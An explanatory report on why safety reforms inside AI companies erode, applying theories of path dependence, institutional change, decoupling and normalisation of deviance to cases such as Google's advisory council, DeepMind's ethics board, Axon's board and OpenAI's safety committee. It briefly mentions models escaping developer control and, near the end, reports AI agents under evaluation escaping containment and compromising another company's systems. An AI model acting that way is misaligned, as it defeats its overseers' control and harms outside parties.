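# Why safety reforms inside AI companies erode, and whether bundled reforms last longer

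## What counts as a safety reform, and what counts as its erosion

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. *California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) legally defines it as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and as a large developer if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. A safety reform is a rule, body, team or practice that such a company adopts to limit harm from its own AI. Companies have adopted many of these reforms since 2014, mostly without being legally required to, and have since weakened, rewritten or dissolved a good number of them.

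The harms range from biased or abusive output to disasters. California's legislators define a catastrophic risk as one where a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might help someone build a weapon, carry out a cyberattack without human supervision, or escape its developer's control.

### Why companies began to bind themselves

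AI companies wrote their own safety rules partly because nobody else had. Aviation and nuclear power built up their safety practices over decades, largely by studying accidents. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, give reasons to doubt that learning from accidents will work for AI, since some possible harms are irreversible and models can gain dangerous abilities before anyone has safeguards ready. They also expect competition to push companies to put speed ahead of safety. A company that takes these worries seriously has a reason to commit itself before that pressure arrives.

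A company that adopts a safety policy also has a reason to want its rivals to adopt one. When Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risk in September 2023, it wanted an approach that was "proportional, iterative, and exportable", where "exportable" meant that rivals could copy it. Governments then pressed companies to adopt such policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish them, and four more joined later. Self-interest also plays some part, since a reputation for safety can help a company hire researchers and get on with regulators.

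There are four main kinds of safety reform. An ethics board is a group of people from outside the product teams who judge what the company should refuse to build or sell. A safety team is a group of researchers who find and reduce dangers in the company's models. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or halt. A publication norm determines what the company discloses about its research, models and tests.

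### Safety frameworks and system cards

Most capability thresholds are part of a safety framework, a company's published policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares twelve of these frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023.

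Most of the twelve follow a similar logic. The company picks a danger, such as help with biological weapons, and works out how a model might cause it. It defines the level of ability that would make this plausible and tests its models against that level, typically during training and again before and after release. If a model reaches that level, the company has to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) more tightly against theft and limit what users can get the model to do. If those safeguards are not ready, the company has to stop, a promise known as the pause commitment.

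Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards in place before releasing the model. A model reaches the "Critical" level if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then needs safeguards while it is still developing the model.

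The pause is the weakest part. METR found conditions for halting release in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Stelling and colleagues found that companies usually soften these conditions with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Some companies also add an escape clause that lets them relax a commitment if rivals do not match it.

A system card is a report that a company publishes with a particular model, covering the tests it ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it applied. The framework states the company's standing commitments, and the card records what it did for one model, so an outsider can check one against the other. Companies began publishing system cards voluntarily, but California law now requires some of this information. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk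 assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved, and it can do so in a system card.

### Five functions, and two ways to arrange them

A framework can stop a model's release only if someone runs the tests, someone has the authority to block it, and someone outside the company notices if that decision is ignored. A safety reform can do five jobs, and each leaves a different gap when nobody does it.

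| Function | What it contributes | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Set a rule | A written standard for when a model is too dangerous to train or release | Managers argue every case from scratch |
| Supply staff | People with the time, skill and computing power to test models | Nobody knows whether a model has crossed the line |
| Hold authority to stop | A person or body with the power to block training or release | Test results reach the decision-makers as advice |
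| Publish information | Results and rule changes that outsiders can read | Outsiders depend on leaks |
| Bring in outside enforcement | A regulator, court or other outside party that can impose a cost | The company can waive its own rule for free |

Each of the four kinds of reform covers only part of this list. A threshold sets a rule, a safety team supplies staff, and a publication norm gets information out. An ethics board has the authority to stop something only if its charter grants it, and many charters do not. None of the four provides outside enforcement, which has to come from a law or a contract and is recent. Stelling and colleagues note that California's law allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own framework, though what would count as a violation is still unclear.

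An isolated reform performs one of the five functions and depends on goodwill for the others. A safety team with no veto, for example, may find something alarming, but it then needs executives to listen, a rule that gives the finding consequences, and permission to tell anyone outside the company.

A bundle is a set of reforms that cover different functions and that the company has designed to depend on one another. Suppose a rule forbids release until the testing team signs a report, the report goes to an officer who can refuse release, and the law requires the company to publish a summary. Anyone who wants to skip the tests must then also deal with the officer and the missing summary. This dependence matters more than the number of parts, so a company whose board, team and framework have nothing to do with one another has three isolated reforms.

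Company documents make bundles look more common than they probably are. METR found some language on accountability in all twelve frameworks, but it counted stated intentions. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which would tell a board whether staff follow the policy. These scores are based on written frameworks, so they don't show whether a company does more than it writes down.

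### Telling erosion from revision

Companies often change their safety rules, and they usually said in advance that they would. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include a plan for updates. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of such documents, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy alone. The number of changes is therefore poor evidence of whether the rules got weaker.

A reform erodes when it loses authority, scope or resources, or is used less, whether or not it keeps its name. A change that causes no such loss is a revision.

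Political scientists have faced the same problem when studying governments that cut back their own laws. In *Does the European Union have a reverse gear?*, Gravey and Jordan (2016) followed 19 European environmental laws that politicians had openly targeted for cuts through 47 rewrites. They compared each version with the one before it, separately tracking the number of instruments, the range of topics and people covered, and how strict the law was. They did not let a gain in one place cancel a loss in another. Sixteen of the 19 laws lost something, but losses were less common than either gains or no change. Some rewrites are hard to call simply stronger or weaker. The 2006 bathing water directive, for example, dropped 26 of the old instruments, added ten and kept six.

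In *Silent Revision*, a study of how AI companies rewrite their frameworks, Zhu (2026) codes a commitment as weakened, and flags it, when it gets stronger in one respect and weaker in another. This makes counting easier but biases the count towards decline, although readers can use the flag to exclude those cases. Recording both the gain and the loss seems safer.

Four tests, put to a reform and its own earlier version, separate erosion from revision:

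1. Did the authority to stop something shrink?
2. Did scope or resources shrink?
3. Does the company still use the reform when doing so is costly?
4. Did the company announce and explain the change?

Authority depends partly on the verbs in a commitment. Zhu ranks commitments by strength, from "must" down to "may", and a company that switches to a weaker verb reduces its obligation even if the rest of the sentence stays the same. Authority also depends on who can overrule whom. An officer who can block a release has less power if the chief executive can immediately reverse the decision.

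A reform's scope is the models and dangers it applies to. Its resources are people, computing power and time. Outsiders can often spot a change in scope by reading the text, but they seldom see a safety team's budget, so evidence on resources tends to come from departing staff and news reports. However, a commitment that disappears from a framework sometimes turns up in a companion document, so Zhu checks for this before calling it removed.

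Use is the hardest to judge. A rule has no effect while every model falls far short of the threshold, so years of compliance in that period prove very little. Better evidence comes from times when the rule would delay a launch or lose a customer, but the text of the rule doesn't show what happened then. Gravey and Jordan left enforcement procedures out of their count because changes to them are hard to interpret without detailed knowledge of how each country implements European law, and an outsider studying an AI company has a similar handicap. Sociologists call the gap between an organisation's formal structure and what it does "decoupling". A board that has never blocked anything is also hard to interpret. It may have no power, or the engineers may have fixed the problems beforehand because they expected it to say no.

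Zhu offers a usable standard for the announcement test, which is whether someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn that a given commitment had changed, and in which direction. The account can announce the change fully, in part (by mentioning the general area but not what changed there), or not at all. California requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. Zhu objects that a justification explains why a framework changed but need not list what changed, so a company can comply and still leave readers to find the changes themselves.

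Unlike the other tests, this one shows whether outsiders can judge a company's reasons for a change, not whether the change is erosion. A company can strengthen a rule without telling anyone. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in 2026, it explained why at length, but the explanation did not undo the loss. Stelling and colleagues argue that without an explanation, outsiders cannot easily tell adaptation from weakening. Calling a change erosion does not imply bad motives or poor judgment. Some early commitments were badly designed, and a company may have been right to give them up.

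### A reform that keeps its name

An invented company, Tarn Systems, sets up a Release Review Board with five members, two of them outsiders, and writes into the charter that no model ships without the board's approval. Eight engineers work for the board full time. The board reviews every new model and every major update. In its first year it holds back a model for six weeks because the model gives usable advice on making a nerve agent, and Tarn loses a large customer over the delay.

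Three years later the board has the same name, the same members and the same page on Tarn's website. The charter now leaves the decision to the chief executive "after consulting the board". Five of the eight engineers have moved to product work, and the board sees only what Tarn calls new generations of models, which excludes most of its releases. When a rival launches in the spring, Tarn ships its own new generation within days and sends the board the test results afterwards. Someone in the legal department replaced the old charter on the website without noting the change. The reform now fails all four tests, though Tarn can still truthfully say that it has a review board with outside members.

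If Tarn had cut the review from six weeks to four days because automated tests now caught the same problems, and had kept the veto and published both charters with its reasons, the change would have been a revision. The board would have spent less time on each model but would have been just as able to do its job.

### Three readings of the record

Real cases are rarely as clear-cut as Tarn's, and people interpret the same changes differently. On the learning reading, the early promises were guesses about a poorly understood technology, and companies have improved them with experience. Anthropic (2026) presented the third version of its policy this way. On the broken-promises reading, companies backed away from their commitments when they became inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts grade AI companies, describes even the leaders in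 safety as "retreating from prior commitments". On the third reading, there was little to break because the structures never bound anyone. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that the companies write, judge and revise their commitments themselves, and that no outside body can demand a justification or impose a consequence.

Much of this dispute is about which baseline to use. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The writer also concedes that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably, or "binding ourselves to the mast". The 2026 rewrite took something away compared with that impression, but under the stated terms Anthropic was using a right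 it had reserved from the start.

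## How institutions keep or lose their rules

A company that writes its own safety rules can usually change them, but that doesn't explain which rules it will change, when, or how. Political scientists and sociologists have studied the same problem in parliaments, welfare states and space agencies. Most of them were not writing about AI, but their theories make fairly definite predictions about which rules last and what erosion looks like from outside.

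### How an early lead becomes hard to reverse

Path dependence is a process in which early steps make later steps in the same direction easier and reversal harder. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist Brian Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive at about the same time and drivers may use either side of the road. At first, nobody cares which side they use. But once one side gets ahead by chance, every new driver has a good reason to join it, and eventually everyone drives there. That side may not be the better one, and by then paying a few drivers to switch would make no difference.

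Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, illustrates path dependence with an urn that holds one red ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another of the same colour, and repeats. In an AI company, red could stand for a decision to delay a model with worrying test results, and black for a decision to ship it anyway. The chance of red on the first draw is 1/2. If red comes up, the urn holds two reds and one black, so the chance of red rises to 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after a second red and 4/5 after a third.

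The chance of drawing three reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice the chance of three heads from a fair coin. Three blacks are just as likely, so half of all such urns begin with three draws of the same colour. Early draws also change the urn's mix far more than late ones. The first draw moves red's share from 50% to either 67% or 33%, but when the urn holds 80 reds and 20 blacks, drawing a black lowers red's share only to 79.2%.

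Drawing on Arthur's later work, Pierson describes four conditions that produce this pattern and argues that they are common in politics. High set-up costs make switching to something else wasteful. Learning makes people better at whatever they already do. Coordination makes an option more valuable as others adopt it. People who expect an option to win choose it early, which helps it win.

Many writers use "path dependence" more loosely, to mean that history matters. Rixen and Viola (2009), in *Uses and Abuses of the Concept of Path Dependence*, object that this lumps together different causes of stability, and they keep the term for processes that reinforce themselves from within. Their narrow definition is the useful one for safety reforms. A safety team may survive for years because the chief executive likes it, yet be no harder to abolish when that chief executive leaves than when it was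 founded.

### What would make a safety reform self-reinforcing

A safety reform can meet all four of Pierson's conditions, but so can the business it is supposed to restrain.

| Condition | In a safety reform | In the commercial business |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up costs | Test equipment, secure computers and specialist staff | Data centres and long contracts |
| Learning | Testers work faster and know where to look | Engineers improve the product as more people use it |
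| Coordination | Customers rely on the test reports, and other company rules refer to them | Other firms build their software on the model |
| Expectations | Product teams plan launches around a review they expect to face | Investors and recruits back the company they expect to lead |

A published framework is easy to write and nearly as easy to rewrite, so it does little by itself to make a reform last. It becomes harder to remove when people have organised their work around it. If customers' contracts require a test report, for example, a manager who wants to abolish the tests has to renegotiate the contracts. Pierson expects this effect to be strongest where several institutions each raise the value of the others, which economists call complementarity.

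The commercial side often has a head start, and technology companies understand this advantage. According to economist W. Brian Arthur's website, Eric Schmidt credited Arthur's ideas for the launch of the Java programming language when Schmidt was chief technology officer of Sun Microsystems.

Arthur's 1983 model also explains why good intentions may not be enough. Two groups of people choose between options A and B. One group prefers A and the other prefers B, but both gain from choosing what earlier people chose. Suppose someone who prefers A values A at 10 and B at 8, plus 0.1 for each person who has already picked that option. Once B is more than 20 people ahead, even those who prefer A choose B, and B's lead can only grow. Similarly, an engineer who would rather test for another month may ship on time once all the tools and deadlines are built around doing so and colleagues expect it.

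Shipping and delaying may also reinforce themselves at different rates. Suppose each decision to ship adds two black balls to the urn, because revenue pays for more staff and computers, while each delay still adds only one red. Black's share then approaches 100% in the long run, even if the first draws are mostly red. In the same way, a reform can get stronger every year and still lose to a business that is getting stronger faster. Nobody has measured these rates inside an AI company, though, and the two courses partly overlap where customers will pay for safety.

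The economists Liebowitz and Margolis, whose criticism Pierson discusses, doubt that harmful lock-in is common. They argue that investors can profit by backing whatever is better in the long run, so markets will usually find it. Pierson replies that many of the benefits go to people other than the investors, and that nobody can patent an institution. His reply seems right for safety reforms. If a test stops a model from helping someone build a weapon, most of the people it protects have no connection with the company.

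### Four ways to change a rule

Even a well-established rule needs defenders. Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, argue that institutions distribute power and resources, so somebody usually wants to change them, and that no rule is precise enough to cover every case. They distinguish four kinds of change:

- Displacement removes a rule and puts another in its place.
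- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones or beside them. Conservatives in Europe could not dismantle public pensions, for example, but they did manage to add voluntary private ones alongside.
- Drift changes a rule's effect because circumstances move while the rule stays the same. Japan's ruling party left parliamentary seats where they were as voters moved to the cities, which gave rural voters extra weight.
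- Conversion turns an existing rule to a new purpose. A French government passed laws in 1981 to strengthen trade unions, and employers used them to set up company-level bodies that competed with the unions.

Rixen and Viola complain that scholars had identified layering and conversion from case studies without predicting when either would occur. Mahoney and Thelen predict the kind of change from whether a rule's defenders can block changes and how much discretion people have in interpreting or enforcing the rule. Each combination favours one kind of change and one kind of person to bring it about.

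| | Low discretion | High discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Strong veto possibilities | Layering, by "subversives" who obey the rule while working to replace it | Drift, by "parasitic symbionts" who need the rule to exist but exploit it against its purpose |
| Weak veto possibilities | Displacement, by "insurrectionaries" who openly attack the rule | Conversion, by "opportunists" who use whatever the rule allows |

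A defender with a veto can stop others from deleting a rule, but often cannot stop them from adding something next to it or make them update it when circumstances change. Discretion matters because drift and conversion both depend on some gap between what a rule requires on paper and what people do under it.

Real changes rarely fit one category. Tarn Systems, the invented company with the Release Review Board, went through three kinds of change at once. Downgrading the board's veto was displacement, narrowing the range of models it saw was close to conversion, and letting its staff dwindle looks like drift. Drift and conversion differ mainly in whether people neglected a rule or deliberately redirected it, and an outsider often can't tell. Van der Heijden (2011), in *Institutional Layering*, reviews 60 years of use of another label, layering, and finds that the concept has itself changed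 incrementally. It is safer to record what happened to a rule's text and to its use before arguing about the label.

### A policy that management can both interpret and amend

Most safety frameworks belong in the bottom row of the table, because no outside body can block a change. Discretion varies by clause and is high wherever the text contains phrases like "as appropriate", which Stelling and colleagues often found in the conditions for a pause. For these clauses the theory predicts conversion, in which management keeps the wording but changes the practice. For example, a review meant to decide whether a model ships becomes a review of how to describe its risks in the system card.

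A precise clause leaves less room for reinterpretation. If it sets a numerical threshold and uses the word "must", a manager who wants a different answer has to rewrite it, so the theory predicts displacement, in which a new rule replaces the old one.

If this is right, counting changes in the text will reveal most of the erosion of precise promises but miss much of the erosion of vague ones. A company that made definite promises could then look worse than one that promised almost nothing, even if both behave the same way. Precise promises still help outsiders, who can see when they are weakened.

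A company that adds an escape clause to its pause commitment is layering, because it keeps the old promise but changes when it applies. The theory predicts layering where somebody can block outright removal, but nobody has the formal power to do that. Either the theory is wrong about that company or somebody has an informal veto. Mahoney and Thelen allow for informal vetoes, and researchers who could leave for a rival could plausibly have one. Their veto would last only as long as they are hard to replace and care about the promise.

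Giving a regulator a real veto would move a policy into the top row, where the likely problems are layering and drift. California's definition of a frontier developer could drift because it depends on how much computing goes into training. If companies learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, the law will miss some of them even though its text hasn't changed.

### Reforms that nobody applies

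Conversion requires that people once used the rule as intended, but sometimes nobody did. Decoupling, a gap between an organisation's formal structure and its practice, can exist from the start. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* describes it as part of a theory about why organisations come to resemble one another.

Investors, regulators and recruits come to expect a responsible company to have certain structures, such as a risk officer or a review board. A company without them looks negligent, whether or not they would do any good, so companies adopt them. Letting these structures strictly govern daily work would slow it down, while dropping them would damage the company's reputation. Management can avoid both problems by keeping the structures and letting daily work carry on separately from them. It then has a reason to keep inspections rare and gentle, since a close look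 would expose the gap between the structures and the work.

This can happen without fraud. People in such organisations generally assume that their colleagues are competent and act in good faith, and they sort out many problems informally. But a decoupled reform can last for decades because it is so easy to keep, so its age is not evidence that it works.

The theory also predicts that companies' published policies will look more alike than their practices. METR found a similar logic in most of the twelve frameworks it compared. But companies that copied a good idea for good reasons would also have similar policies, so the similarity can't show whether the theory is right without evidence of how companies use their frameworks.

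### The Challenger launch

Normalisation of deviance leads to a similar gap, but it begins with people who take the rule seriously. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one booster rocket.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, argued against launching because of the forecast cold. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the company first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, but that its managers then reversed this position while its engineers continued to object. The commission also noted that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to that night's teleconference.

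The Commission concluded that those who decided to launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, rejects concealment as an explanation. She writes that everyone at NASA knew about the problem and its history, and that their judgment of the risk is what needs explaining. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* treats the launch as a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. She worked mainly from documents NASA produced at the time. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports that she did so because she expected hindsight to distort people's memories.

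Those documents recorded a series of small steps. Engineers found that hot gas had eroded an O-ring, investigated, and applied a fix. One fix was a heat-resistant putty, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. When the shuttle returned safely, the engineers concluded that they understood the erosion and that the joint could tolerate it, and they assessed the next flight on that basis. Later warnings were hard to interpret. After a flight with damage, the next might have little or none, and some of the worst cases had such unusual causes that nobody expected them to recur. Other damage appeared so often that it began to look normal. Eventually NASA waived its own O-ring requirements instead of halting flights to redesign the joint, according to Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*.

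These decisions went through the proper channels. NASA's Flight Readiness Review had four tiers and was meant to be adversarial, but the upper tiers depended on the project engineers for data and analysis, so they confirmed the judgments they received. Vaughan uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way the division of labour kept those responsible for safety from seeing how serious the problem was, without anyone having to hide anything. NASA's internal safety staff could not run their own tests, and an independent outside panel visited infrequently. Schedule and budget pressure favoured launching over a long study of a fault that the shuttle seemed to survive.

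### Do AI companies follow the same pattern?

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind three disasters: Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It identifies four mechanisms in these cases and argues that all four are now at work in AI.

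Production pressure makes safety work look like delay. At NASA it gradually reversed the burden of proof, so engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to show it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues think people who urge caution in AI companies face the same demand. False assurance from prior success is the habit of treating a release without a disaster as evidence that the next, more capable model will also be safe. Structural secrecy arises because researchers, product teams and executives work separately, so someone may document a worrying test result without anyone acting on it.

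The fourth mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee, and Barkett and colleagues compare this with AI companies that define, run and enforce their own tests. The comparison is loose because the aviation regulator had real powers and delegated some of them, while AI companies started out with no equivalent overseer.

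The term "deviance" poses a similar difficulty because it requires a norm to deviate from. NASA could waive requirements it had already written, but AI companies are still writing their standards as they release models. Their older frameworks can help supply that norm, because each is a dated record of what the company considered acceptable.

The evidence from inside AI companies is also much thinner than Vaughan's. Barkett and colleagues rely largely on published policies and the public statements of researchers who left, and they concede that this evidence fits learning as well as it fits normalisation. They chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, but acknowledge that such cases can't show how often the process ends in failure. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in five industries, including healthcare and rail. But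 official inquiries seldom cover organisations that were right to relax a rule.

The Challenger investigation illustrates the danger of studying only failures. The Presidential Commission plotted the flights with O-ring damage against temperature, and no obvious pattern appeared. The link with temperature became much clearer when the Commission added the undamaged flights, none of which had launched in the cold. A fair study of AI companies would likewise need to include the rules that companies relaxed without harm and those they kept under pressure.

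### Telling decoupling from normalisation

Decoupling and normalisation can both end with a review board that stops nothing, but they should leave different evidence behind.

| Evidence | Decoupling | Normalisation of deviance |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of the gap | Present at or soon after adoption | Widens over many releases |
| Review records | Few serious reviews, or reviews held after the decision | Regular reviews that build on earlier approvals |
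| Staff beliefs | Many know that the structure changes little | Most sincerely think the risk is acceptable |
| Attitude to inspection | Management keeps it rare or superficial | Management may welcome it and expect to pass |
| Useful remedy | Inspectors who check whether anyone applies the rule | Fresh safety evidence for each release, from people who can run their own tests |

The remedies differ because an inspector who checked only whether reviews took place would have found little wrong at NASA. One process can also turn into the other. If exceptions become routine, staff may stop expecting the review to change anything, and a board that once worked becomes decoupled from what the company does.

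Most of this evidence is internal, so outsiders must rely mainly on the published revisions. Barkett and colleagues suggest using these to distinguish learning from the normalisation of deviance. If a company is learning, its revisions should follow new safety information and qualify or strengthen its capability thresholds. If deviance is becoming normal, its revisions should follow competitive events such as a rival's launch, use more permissive language, and further entrench provisions for matching competitors.

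The timing of a change will often be ambiguous, because a company preparing a new model may be weighing fresh test results and a rival's launch in the same month. The direction of change is probably more informative, since a company that is learning should tighten its rules after bad news as readily as it loosens them after good news. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is one case to examine. In that incident, as Barkett and colleagues recount, AI agents undergoing evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's live systems.

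## Ethics boards and advisory councils

A company can quickly announce an ethics board by naming a few respected people and promising to listen to them. The board's influence on decisions depends on who appoints its members, what information they can see, whether they can block anything, who funds their work, and what happens when they object.

Some US government bodies have strong protection on most of these points. Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, points to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its leaders serve staggered 14-year terms, the president cannot dismiss them without cause, and the bank earns its own money from interest on government securities. By contrast, a chief executive who picks a board's members, can replace them and controls their budget can discourage objections without having to overrule them.

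### Google's nine-day council

Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, named eight outsiders to it, including a philosopher, a former diplomat and the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He gave them no power over any product. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, Walker (2019) wrote that they would meet four times that year to discuss problems such as facial recognition, and that Google planned to publish a summary.

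Google ended its AI ethics council on April 4, nine days after announcing it. Within a week of the announcement, one member had pulled out and Google staff were petitioning to remove another, according to BloombergQuint's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Thousands of employees signed the petition, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. They objected to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, over what they described as her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views.

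The council failed at the first step, appointment. Google had chosen all eight members, and thousands of its employees would not accept one of them. The employees had an informal veto of the kind Mahoney and Thelen allow for, though they used it against one member and ended the whole council. Walker had said the council would serve for the rest of 2019, but Google closed it early, announcing the decision in a short note at the top of his original post.

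None of the four forms of gradual change quite fits a reform that disappears. Displacement is the closest, since Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions", but Google did not name a replacement. The episode also doesn't show whether Google would have taken the council's advice, because the council ended before giving any.

### DeepMind's board with nothing yet to decide

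DeepMind's founders tried to secure more than an advisory role for their ethics board. Google agreed to set up the board when it bought the London laboratory in 2014, for a reported $400 million to $650 million. According to 9to5Google, which drew on an investigation by the magazine 1843, the two companies had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. The contract gave an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) that DeepMind might build.

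This was a remarkable power to get from a buyer, and a contract backed it. But the board had nothing to control until DeepMind built a kind of system that did not yet exist, and meanwhile everyone at DeepMind depended on Google for money and computers. Outsiders also did not know who was on the board, although all three founders were rumoured to be members. If Google had overruled the board, few people would have been able to tell.

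The founders evidently wanted more protection, because they spent years negotiating for legal independence. One idea was a structure like a nonprofit's, so that no single corporation would control such powerful technology. Google refused, citing how much it had invested. Fudzilla (2021) reported that co-founder Demis Hassabis told staff in April 2021 that the talks were over, and that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. Another co-founder, Mustafa Suleyman, sat on that board after moving to Google.

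Path dependence helps explain the failure. The founders had the most leverage before the sale, when they could still walk away, and each year of Google's funding made separation harder. The outcome looks like displacement, in which review by the parent company's executives replaced control by a separate body. It could also be layering, if the 2014 agreement still exists alongside the newer board. The newer board had real projects to review, which may have made it more useful day to day, but most of its members worked for the company whose interests they might need to oppose.

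DeepMind's health unit tried a more open arrangement. In 2016, while building an app called Streams with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, it appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its work. The reviewers could publish their findings, and they issued annual reports in 2017 and 2018, but they could not block anything the unit did. In November 2018 Google announced that it would absorb the Streams team, and the panel ended.

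Access and publication worked reasonably well in this case, but the reviewers' role depended on the unit that had appointed them, so a reorganisation could end it without anyone having to reject their findings. This began as drift, since the organisation changed around the panel, but Google could have reappointed the reviewers and did not.

### The consultation that Axon skipped

Axon makes Tasers and police body cameras, not frontier AI, but members of its AI ethics board left an unusually detailed account of how the board failed. According to *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (Policing Project, 2022), the board was four years old and had 13 members from fields such as computer science, policing and civil liberties.

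More than a year before the break, Axon told the board that it was considering a Taser-armed drone that police would use to disarm someone from a distance instead of shooting them. In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot and began a public report on the proposal. Later that month a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On June 2 Axon announced a much larger plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and link them to surveillance cameras.

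Nine members resigned on June 6. They explained in the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) that they had always understood their role was advisory and that Axon had rejected their advice before, but that this time it had "bypassed" its commitment to consult them. Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not, and must have objected to something beyond the original idea of an armed drone.

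MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, defended the idea by saying that the drone could save lives and that the proposal belonged in the public conversation about school safety. Axon could have consulted its board of 13 advisers first and still opened the question to that broader debate.

Decoupling describes this better than any of the four forms of change. The terms of Axon's promise to consult the board stayed the same, but the company ignored the promise when the chief executive was in a hurry, so the reform failed the test of use under pressure. Axon had followed the board's advice in earlier years, so the gap between policy and practice developed later.

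### How OpenAI's committee gained power

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has instead become more independent, at least on paper. Unlike the other bodies, it consists of directors, who have legal duties and a formal role in governing the company. OpenAI created it in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Fortune (2024) listed chief executive Sam Altman among its members, so he was helping to oversee his own management. He left that September, when OpenAI announced a reorganisation in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024).

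| Date | Place in the organisation | Members | Power over releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Committee of OpenAI's board | Altman, three other directors and several senior staff | Makes recommendations to the full board |
| September 2024 | "Independent" oversight committee of the board | Zico Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman | Can delay a release, "along with the full board" |
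| October 2025 | Committee of the nonprofit that controls the company | Four people, with Kolter still in the chair | Can require safeguards or halt a release |
| September 2026 | Same | Paul Christiano joins | Same |

The October 2025 change came when OpenAI restructured its business and two state attorneys general set conditions. One condition bars the committee's chair from sitting on the company's own board (Delaware News, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). Another requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security questions (memorandum published by the California Attorney General, 2025).

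These steps are layering, since each one added powers or protections to an existing committee. Layering strengthened the reform here, though it often weakens one. Weissman, a critic quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), called the nonprofit's control of the company "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values, but there is now some evidence about its committee.

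### Two delays that nobody outside can identify

Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to Lopatto and Field, who covered the trial, he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". In a longer excerpt of the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, Kolter added that the committee had on many other occasions asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

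Kolter's court testimony is the best evidence that any of these bodies has delayed a frontier model. He did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. Because management agreed to both requests, the testimony also doesn't show what would happen if Altman badly wanted to launch and the committee refused. There is no public record of the committee permanently stopping a release.

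Neither of two delays that OpenAI announced is known to be one of the two Kolter described in his testimony. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reports that Altman postponed a model in July 2025 to allow more safety tests. That could be one of Kolter's two, but nobody has publicly linked them. In August 2026, after Kolter's testimony, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) attributes that decision to the company's Preparedness Framework.

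### What the committee gets to hear

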